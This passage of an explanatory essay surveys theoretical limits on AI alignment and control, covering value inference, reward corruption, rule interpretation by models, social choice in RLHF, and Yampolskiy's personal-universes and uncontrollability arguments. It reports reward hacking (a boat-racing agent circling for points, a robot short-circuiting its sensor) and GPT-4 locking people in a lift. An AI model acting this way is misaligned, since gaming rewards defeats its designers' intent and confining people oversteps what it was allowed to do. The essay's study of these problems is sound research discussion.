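| What Ana wants | Score for A | Score for B | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score | Cake |
| Salad | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower score, through weakness of will | Cake |
| Neither in particular | 0 | 0 | Follows a habit | Cake |

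A helpful AI should keep buying cake if the first description is right, but keep cake out of the house if the second is. Watching Ana for longer would not show which is right, because all three predict cake every time. An AI that was 90 percent sure at the start that Ana wanted cake would still be 90 percent sure after a thousand dinners.

The AI could ask Ana what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour. It is evidence of what she wants only if the AI assumes that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

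Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes R and p. "Takes the lower score" is about as short as "takes the higher score", so every description has a counterpart that is about as simple but gives the person the opposite wishes. Descriptions like the third are among the simplest because they only record what the person does.

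Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would consider right is more complex than these. It would have to include every bias and its exact strength, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. But the mirror image alone is enough to show that an AI cannot use simplicity to decide whether to buy the cake.

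Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. Ana's friends might all agree that the cake is a lapse, because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. The researchers call these normative assumptions and say that an AI needs them too. Their theorem rules out learning someone's wishes from behaviour without any such assumptions. It still allows for building good assumptions into the AI, though an AI with bad ones could be confidently wrong.

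### Rewards that mislead

Developers can also give an AI a number to maximise that stands in for what they want. A common objection is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated about monetary policy. Howe and Yampolskiy quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as unproven, but it is easy to see why it often holds.

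Suppose an AI scores many plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's real value plus an error. If values and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over the average plan will be error. The score overstates the winner's value but is still useful, because the winner is likely to be better than average. But if a few bad plans have enormous errors in their favour, the winner will probably be one of those, and a more thorough search is more likely to find one.

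*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI that found such an error in a boat-racing game. The AI scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. In both cases the reward the AI observes differs from the true reward, which reflects what its designers wanted. The paper calls this difference reward corruption.

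They proved that if the true reward and its corruption could take any form, every strategy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst possible. Let the true reward at each step be between 0 and 1. The proof runs as follows:

1. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r.
2. The corruption in the mirror world also differs, in just such a way that the AI observes the same rewards in both worlds.
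3. The AI therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns 80 points in 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other.

The robot cannot tell whether the shower is a faulty source of reward or whether it is truly good and baking cakes is bad. As with Ana, the same evidence fits a goal and its opposite.

Real sensors do not fail in every conceivable way, so this theorem alone has little bearing on practice. But Everitt and colleagues also proved that an AI can do almost as badly as possible when only two situations give false rewards and good situations are common. This can happen even if the AI treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one.

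Better feedback can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns how good the shower is only while standing in it, where its sensor is faulty. If it could also learn about the shower from elsewhere, such as from a person's judgement or a story, it could compare the reports. If at most q situations distort the reports received there, and the robot receives reports from more than 2q situations, the majority of those reports will always be right. Five situations are therefore enough if two might be faulty. A single situation would also be enough if it were known to be reliable.

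But a majority doesn't help if every report contains the same error, as might happen if a person misjudged the shower wherever the robot asked. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI then choose at random among options that look good, instead of always taking the one that looks best. This works better when truly good options greatly outnumber those with false rewards.

### Asking questions and sharing assumptions

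A human assistant asked to book "something near the station" might know the usual price range and ask only about the dates. Howe and Yampolskiy recommend a similar arrangement, in which an AI that detects ambiguity leaves the decision to a person. They also describe a case in which this might fail. If two business partners had always agreed to each other's contracts, an AI trained on their records might see no reason for doubt in the first bad one and accept it without asking.

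Some vagueness may even help when people and machines use words differently. *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* studies this situation with computational models. It suggests that a machine should start with a moderately ambiguous code with a new user, which makes the differences easier to overcome.

Language models also learn many shared assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI could not get this kind of information from behaviour alone. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that earlier writers on AI risk had expected this to be much harder. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the same year that models learn human values easily and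 early in training.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it act on them. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that understanding to rob them. The reply is right that understanding is not enough, but Barnett's point still weakens the claim that nobody can put human wishes into a usable form, because developers can have a model that understands those wishes judge another AI's plans. However, the other AI would then be aiming for the judge's approval, and a more capable AI would be better at finding plans that the judge wrongly approves.

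*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* finds that telling an AI to be good or fair has worked remarkably well for such a simple method, but gives developers little basis for predicting what the AI will do in a new context. An AI told to be "just" will rely on whatever it learned the word to mean, which may vary with language and era.

### How models read written rules

AI companies now write long documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show how much can depend on the reading of a rule. They told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic,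 GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because it decided that confining them longer might do more harm than good.

He and colleagues then adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether replies from real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, that happened in more than 85 percent. This measure makes disagreement look large because it counts even a single dissent. If each model independently departed from the usual reading in only 13 percent of cases, at least one would do so in about half. On the five most disputed rules, the models generally agreed more when all were told to use the same method of interpretation.

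More capable models also disagree about harder cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve leading models gave substantially different kinds of answers to more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether 5,000 replies complied with the Model Spec. Pairs of judges agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

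In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the reply complied because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. The requirement's wording could support either reading.

Some requests may have no reply that satisfies every rule. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and found that 9.7 percent of the requests the models disagreed on most led all five to break the Model Spec, compared with 0.7 percent of those they disagreed on least. The researchers traced some of these failures to conflicts between rules, such as assuming the user's best intentions and avoiding harm. The rates are probably much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that set values against each other.

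A single model can also interpret the same rule differently depending on which other rules it is given. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole set.

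A model's verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when there were 57. Some of this increase occurs because more rules create more chances for error. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1 percent of its separate checks, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 44 percent of the time. But such false alarms do not explain why the models became more lenient about most individual rules when they saw the whole set. These included a rule about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy, which developers would not want a model to relax. Liao and colleagues substantially reduced the inconsistency by training a model to make its verdicts match.

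Rules also have to be combined into a decision. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares several ways of using one list of principles to choose between two replies, such as giving the list to a language model or letting each principle vote and following the majority. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that different methods agreed only 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips.

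Dong and colleagues define ambiguity as disagreement among a chosen group of readers about a chosen set of cases. If x is the share of readers who think a rule permits a case, the case scores

4x(1 − x)

An even split among readers scores 1 for ambiguity, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36 and unanimity scores 0. Under this definition, a rule can be clear to one group and ambiguous to another. Unanimous readers can still misunderstand what the writer wanted. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation (2026)* warns that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a text is unambiguous.

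More detailed rules help reduce ambiguity. *Escaping the Agreement Trap (2026)* examined 37,286 moderation decisions on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, using the same AI model with three versions of the forum's rules. The model rated 18.2 percent of decisions as ambiguous when it saw only the rules' titles, 8.8 percent with short descriptions and 7.4 percent with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. Most of the reduction came from adding the short descriptions. A forum can leave the remaining ambiguous cases to a moderator and restore a post if the moderator wrongly removes it. An AI could likewise ask a person about unclear cases, but if nobody could undo the action, it would have to recognise the ambiguity and ask before acting.

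## Whether the wishes of many people can be combined

An AI that knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to decide what to do when their wishes conflicted. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that merging everyone's moral preferences is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He draws partly on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its most famous result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s.

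### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a town asks an AI to choose between an arts centre (A), a bridge (B) and a clinic (C). Three residents rank the projects as follows:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The AI could hold a majority vote on each pair. Residents 1 and 3 prefer the arts centre to the bridge, and residents 1 and 2 prefer the bridge to the clinic. But residents 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the arts centre, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever project the AI picks, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

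The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses these rankings to introduce Arrow's question, which was whether any other rule could do better. He wanted a rule that met five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
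- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options.

A simpler version of the theorem has a very short proof. It replaces the ban on dictators with a stronger demand, that the rule treat all people alike and all options alike. With three people and no ties in their own rankings, the rule must then handle every two-to-one split in the same way:

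1. If the majority wins every such split, the residents' rankings produce a cycle.
2. If the minority wins, they produce the same cycle in reverse.
3. Every two-to-one split must therefore end in a tie.
4. Now let two residents rank the projects A, B, C and the third C, A, B. A ties with C, and C ties with B, so A must tie with B.
5. But all three residents prefer A to B, so a tie breaks the third condition.

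Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Arrow's theorem as a trade-off. No rule can meet all five conditions, but people might accept one that meets four, or one that fails only for rankings that rarely occur.

### Ways to reach a compromise

Most voting rules give up independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, regard this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow, at least where people supply only rankings and nobody should have a veto. They give an example with 23 voters:

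| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
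- Ranked pairs starts from the majority votes on each pair. These form a cycle, so it ignores the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 over B, and B comes first.

Arrow's theorem leaves people with many usable rules but no neutral way to choose among them. If voters can foresee which rule will favour them, they may argue about the rule instead of the options. Still, countries and clubs often settle on voting rules, usually before anyone knows which decisions will come up.

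Another way out is to collect more than rankings. Arrow ruled this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But the AI could ask the three residents to rate each project from 0 to 10:

| Resident | Arts centre | Bridge | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 13 |

The bridge wins, and totals can never form a cycle. But they are fair only if an 8 means the same to everyone. People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If resident 1 lowered the bridge from 8 to 0, its total would fall to 10 and the arts centre, resident 1's favourite, would win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any rule that does not use chance and can produce more than two outcomes either has a dictator or sometimes gives people a reason to adapt their votes to how others vote.

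A rule that picks one person at random and does what they want gives nobody a reason to lie about their wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example of a manipulation-proof rule for training AI. The rule is harsh, though, because it ignores everyone else's wishes once it has picked that person.

Cycles also disappear if people disagree only in certain ways. Room temperature, which Roman Yampolskiy gave as an example of something people should not have to compromise on (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), is one of the easier disagreements to settle. Suppose three people's favourite temperatures are 18, 21 and 24 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Then 21 degrees beats any other temperature by at least two votes to one.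 Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have preferences of this shape along one scale, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern.

Yampolskiy's other example is a holy site that two religions both claim, and it has no middle value to vote for. The two sides might still bargain. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two people should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

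(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Each u is how much a person values the agreement, and each d is how much they value what they would have without one. Nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because doubling the scale used to measure one person's values doubles every product and leaves the best agreement unchanged. If both religions would rather use the site on alternate days than fight over it, an AI could find such a deal. Nash's solution favours whoever has less to lose if talks fail, so the agreement reflects existing inequalities of power.

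### Choices about who will exist

Better information about people's wishes would not resolve every conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) thinks that an AI may be able to avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem, but not those set by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems in population ethics. This field compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

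One simple rule is to add up everyone's wellbeing. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 points each, have a total of 1 trillion points. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 point each, have 2 trillion, so the second world ranks higher. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Ranking by average wellbeing avoids this, but it can rank adding a person in misery above adding people with good lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. For example, if ten people have 100 points each, adding one person in misery, at −10, lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people with good lives, at 50 each, lowers it to 75. Arrhenius listed six conclusions that most people would want to avoid, and proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of them.

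Eckersley infers that an AI should not have one fixed utility function, a formula that ranks all outcomes by giving each a number. An AI with such a function would act on at least one of the six conclusions without any doubt. Eckersley would have it treat its objectives as uncertain, either by leaving some comparisons undecided or by spreading its belief over several rankings. With the second option, the AI must have a minimum amount of doubt. If n conditions cannot all hold together, every ranking breaks at least one, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of at least 1/n of being broken, or 1/6 when there are six conditions.

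The theorem is a reason for caution in AIs that make very large decisions, but it does not stop people from building a useful AI. An AI that schedules hospital appointments never needs to compare populations of different sizes. An AI that did need to compare them could look for plans that every plausible ranking accepts, or leave the choice to people. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, in which case the theorem presents no obstacle, but anyone who rejects that conclusion would object to an AI that acted on it.

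### The vote inside AI training

AI companies already combine many people's wishes when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each response, on the assumption that a rater will prefer response x to response y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Developers train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each response a single score, even when raters disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a "hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces.

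Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to this kind of training and concluded that meeting the theorem's other conditions would require giving all authority to a single rater. Standard training avoids this by violating the independence condition. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present a proof that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for each response, the reward model ranks responses as a Borda count would. A response does well if raters tend to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, and critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness.

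Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of a losing response can also make that response win. This weakness matters more for language models than for elections, because models can produce endless versions of the same answer. Suppose three of five raters prefer response A to response B, so A wins. If we then add a paraphrase of B that every rater likes slightly less than B, A still beats a random alternative 60 percent of the time. But B beats A 40 percent of the time and its paraphrase 100 percent of the time, an average of 70 percent, so B wins although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Developers who use it have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

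Training can even override a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for reward models that multiply each feature of a response by a fixed weight and add up the results. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one rater. In the following version, the rater cares ten times as much about accuracy as about politeness:

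| Response | Politeness | Accuracy | Value to the rater | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers C to B. But the model has limited weight to share between the two features, and A differs from B and C far more than B and C differ from each other. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on politeness. The model then gets both comparisons with A right but the comparison between B and C wrong. With several raters, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way, even if the developers set no limit.

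Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models can also fail, including small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They found that the simple weighted models always respect unanimity in an idealised case, when the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Developers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing better comparisons. The theorems show that the failure can happen with some sets of data, but not how often it happens in practice.

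Pairwise comparisons also do not show how strongly people feel. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent or may form two camps that detest each other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases but that, under mild assumptions, two can. The difference matters to developers who want to favour broad approval. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest, but a rule that multiplies values, as Nash's does, ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

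Another theorem in the survey limits how much average satisfaction training can guarantee. Let η measure how reliably raters choose the response they like better. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the highest average satisfaction possible. Standard training, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, guarantees at most about half as much. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because a reliable rater with a slight preference is as likely to choose the response they prefer as one with a strong preference, so the choices reveal less about how strong the preferences are.

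A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit of 2/η. Without using scores, it trains a model whose responses would at least tie with any other model's in a vote. Where majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes its answers. For Conitzer's 23 voters, it would choose A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against any single option, this mixture gains as many votes as it loses on average. Mixing suits a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, but it is less attractive for a town that can build only one project or for a decision that nobody can reverse.

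How often cycles occur depends on how people disagree. With three options and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9 percent as the number of raters grows. When each rater prefers options closer to their own ideal, as with room temperature, the chance is zero for any odd number of raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain with enough raters, but that cannot be true of every kind of disagreement.

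Developers can also change the voting rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed loss functions that reproduce several rules, each with its own strengths. But no rule can make up for asking the wrong people. A model trained on the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect the preferences of society (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

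Some researchers no longer try to fit a single model to everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or adapt a shared one to each user after a few choices. They warn that a model fitted to one person may narrow what that person reads and reinforce what they already believe. Yampolskiy's own solution is about as personalised as possible.

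### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that researchers will solve the first and sets the third aside. To avoid having to combine values, he proposes that superintelligent AI should give each person their own simulated universe. The AI would fit the universe to that person's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would adjust it as their values changed.

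People could enter these universes either in their own bodies, with robots feeding and caring for them, or as software copies of their minds. They could live as kings or slaves, and ask for danger and hardship as well as comfort. An "undo button" would reverse actions they regretted. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they forgot they were in a simulation. They could also visit one another, or share a universe if they agreed on its values, with the option to separate later in a "divorce".

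Yampolskiy proposes giving each person their own simulated universe, so that nobody has to agree with anyone else. The problem of aligning an AI with eight billion people at once would be split into eight billion separate problems, each involving one person. Arrow's theorem would not be an obstacle inside a universe, because the owner is meant to be a dictator there. People already do a modest version of this when they live in separate homes and set their own thermostats. Yampolskiy calls his proposal "strictly superior" for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less well served.

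### What people would still have to share

All the universes would run on physical machines, which need power, repairs and protection. Yampolskiy would leave these tasks to another superintelligence, a kind of operating system for the real world. He expects the real world to be easier to secure once most people, with their complicated wishes, have moved out of it. It may be easier to secure against threats from people, but everyone's life would then depend on one system, and a single fault in it could end every universe at once.

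People would also have to divide the computing power. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes. However large the supply, some wishes could use all of it, such as a wish for as many happy descendants as possible. Disagreement over shares can bring back the very cycle that the proposal is meant to avoid. Here are three ways to divide computing power among three people:

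| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Y | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | 60% |

If each person wants as much as possible, Y beats X by two votes to one, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. Equal shares would also lose to X. People might still accept equal shares as fair without a vote, but they would have to agree on who gets a share. Yampolskiy suggests that copies of a person taken at different ages could each live in their own simulation. If every copy got a full share, someone who made 99 copies would control a hundred times as much computing power as someone who made none.

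Simulated inhabitants raise a harder problem. Most people would not want to live alone, so the AI would have to fill their universes with convincing characters. Yampolskiy suggests that these could be philosophical zombies, beings that act like people but feel nothing, but nobody knows how to check whether they feel anything. If the characters can suffer, a universe built for a cruel owner would trap everyone else in it, and a fair system would have to count their wishes too. In the interview, Yampolskiy said that a game in which children are literally tortured seems unethical. Somebody would then have to decide which wishes to refuse, and people disagree about that too.

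Other people want a shared reality. A woman who loves her husband may want him and not a perfect imitation, and if he prefers a different universe, one of them will not get what they want. The "divorce" option protects the person who wants to leave but doesn't help the one who wants the other to stay. Parents and young children cannot simply separate. Yampolskiy would settle the dispute over the holy site by making two virtual ones, but believers may care about that site because of what they think happened there, and a copy would not have that history. He lists the effect of living in a "fake" world on people's wellbeing as a question for further study.

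Finally, people have wishes about how others live, and not all of them are malicious. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a very limited right to decide one's own affairs can conflict with unanimity. Imagine a violent game that needs so much computing power that only one person can play it. Vera disapproves of the game and would like nobody to play, but she would rather play it herself than let Liam enjoy it. Liam would most like Vera to play, because he thinks she is too prim, and would next like to play it himself. Three reasonable principles then form a cycle:

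1. Vera decides whether she plays, so "nobody plays" ranks above "Vera plays".
2. Both of them prefer "Vera plays" to "Liam plays".
3. Liam decides whether he plays, so "Liam plays" ranks above "nobody plays".

A society could break the cycle by ignoring wishes about other people's private lives, as liberal societies often do. This policy is sensible, but people would have to adopt it together, and some would object. Personal universes would therefore remove many disagreements about how each person should live, but not those about power, rights and who counts as a person.

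### Whether the proposal fits the uncontrollability thesis

The proposal requires a superintelligence to run the hardware safely for as long as anyone lives in a simulation. In 2020 Yampolskiy argued that nobody can keep such a system safely under control. He still republished the proposal online that September as *Solution To Value Agregation*, and a journal version, *Metaverse*, followed. In the 2024 interview he said that with personal universes "substrate alignment is the only thing we need to solve", meaning alignment of the system that runs the simulations. He also said there that he saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligences.

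These positions are logically consistent. Under the proposal, people would not need to merge everyone's values if they could learn each person's values and secure the machines. According to the uncontrollability thesis, they could not secure the machines. Someone who holds both views can regard personal universes as a correct answer to one part of a problem that has no complete solution, although on Yampolskiy's own account nobody could ever use them safely.

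Some of the advantages he claims are harder to reconcile with the thesis. In the 2019 paper, he argues that any existential risk from an AI's failure would be confined to the simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants. This might be true of an AI that runs one universe and cannot affect anything outside it, but not of the system that runs the hardware. Even a flawless version would not give people control as he later defined it, because they would decide everything within their universes but nothing about the machines that keep them alive. In the interview, he counted as a bad outcome a future in which people are safe but not in control, "like animals in a zoo".

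The proposal also weakens one argument for the thesis. If personal universes would work with a controllable superintelligence, then disagreement between people is not what makes a superintelligence uncontrollable. Control does not require everyone to want the same thing. A government or company could fully control an AI and use it in ways most people hated. That would be unjust and possibly disastrous, but somebody could still switch the AI off.

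## Joining the limits into a claim about control

The limits above concern things people might want from an AI, such as an explanation, a forecast or a proof of safety. People could lack perfect versions of all of these and still be able to switch the AI off. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy tries in two ways to connect the separate limits to the claim that AI cannot be controlled. He argues first that each of his four kinds of control fails, and second that controlling an AI would require solving problems already known to be unsolvable. He also relies on an unproven premise, that a less intelligent agent cannot permanently control a more intelligent one.

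### An order that nobody can obey

Under explicit control, an AI carries out the literal order. Yampolskiy offers a short proof that this cannot always work:

1. Give the AI the order "Disobey!"
2. If the AI obeys, it disobeys, so it has violated the order.
3. If the AI disobeys, it has also violated the order.
4. Either way it has not followed the order, so people do not completely control it.

He took the idea from Gödel's theorem and the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." His alternative wording, "Disobey my orders", makes the argument cleaner. An AI can disobey this order without paradox by continuing to obey its other orders. But no AI could obey it, because obeying it would include disobeying it. So no AI can obey every order that someone might give.

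This is correct, but the person who gives the order "Disobey!" loses nothing. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey uses "control" to mean bringing about chosen states of the world, and "Disobey!" does not describe one. Yampolskiy distinguishes it from an order that cannot be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but neither order would leave the person who gave it worse off. Designers could also limit the orders a machine accepts, just as a lift can obey every button because none means "disobey".

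Brcic and Yampolskiy also criticize the proof in their survey, writing that it rules out perfect control only "in degenerate conditions" that involve self-reference, and that it applies equally to controlling people and to controlling oneself. For example, a sergeant can shout "Disobey!" at a soldier, and anyone can resolve to break the resolution they are making. If the proof showed that nobody can control an AI, it would also show that sergeants cannot control soldiers. The two researchers leave the other three kinds of control open for further research. Even so, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 journal version, repeats both the proof and the promise to cover all four kinds.

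### Leaving the decision to the AI

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is mostly an argument against coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. The AI would do what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agreed. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass without knowing that the water is poisoned. If he knew, he would want a different glass, so the AI would bring him that one.

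Yampolskiy calls humanity as it is now H₀ and the extrapolated version H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI acts on the values of H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀.
2. Those values differ from ours, since an advisor with the same values as ours would not be very useful.
3. People today would not accept such a sudden change of values, so the AI must either force the new values on them or turn them into different people.
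4. In both cases, people today are neither safe nor in control.

He adds that the improved humanity might decide that having children is wrong, and die out. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described a similar case, in which a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing and concludes that it would be best if no conscious beings existed in future.

The second step is doubtful. A doctor is useful to patients because she knows more about medicine than they do, even if they all want exactly the same thing. The third step leaves out that, in Yudkowsky's proposal, people's wishes also govern how the extrapolation is done. If people would hate to be hurried into new values, a correct extrapolation should account for that. Metzinger's case is harder to dismiss, because an argument that convinced wiser versions of ourselves might still appal us.

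Yampolskiy is right that people would lose control. This follows from his definition of delegated control, and Yudkowsky accepts that at some point the programmers would make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. It does not follow that people would also be unsafe. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of babies, who have much more capable adults looking after them. They are not in control, but they are far better off than they would be without parents.

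### The two kinds in between

Yampolskiy gives implicit and aligned control only a few sentences. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes and concludes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both".

Failure at both extremes does not imply failure in the middle. Suppose explicit control scores 100 for control and 0 for safety, delegated control scores 0 for control and 100 for safety, and every arrangement in between gains a point of one by losing a point of the other. No arrangement scores 100 on both, but one scores 50 on both. That is enough if people need at least 40 of each, but not if they need 60. A trade-off alone therefore doesn't show whether any arrangement is good enough. The trade-off also need not be one for one. A prompt such as "Are you sure you want to delete this file?" prevents many accidents and still leaves the decision to the user.

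Yampolskiy's description of the trade-off is also hard to follow. He writes that people can give up control to gain safety, but also that an AI's increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety". If autonomy reduced both control and safety, there would be nothing to trade, and the least autonomous AI would be best on both counts. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short popular version of the paper in Daily Philosophy, is clearer. He writes there that a more capable AI can better protect people, but its autonomy brings a risk that it will turn out unfriendly. That is plausible, but he does not estimate either effect. In the 2020 paper he even allows that a system with the right balance could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

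A reader on LessWrong made a similar complaint in response to a summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen. The reader agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but thought the paper handled two extremes poorly and did not support the claim that nothing in between could work. The reader said the arguments were about "grossly non-central semantics". Linda Linsefors, who also gave feedback, thought the summary had picked out some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its collection of impossibility results from other fields.

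### Results borrowed from other fields

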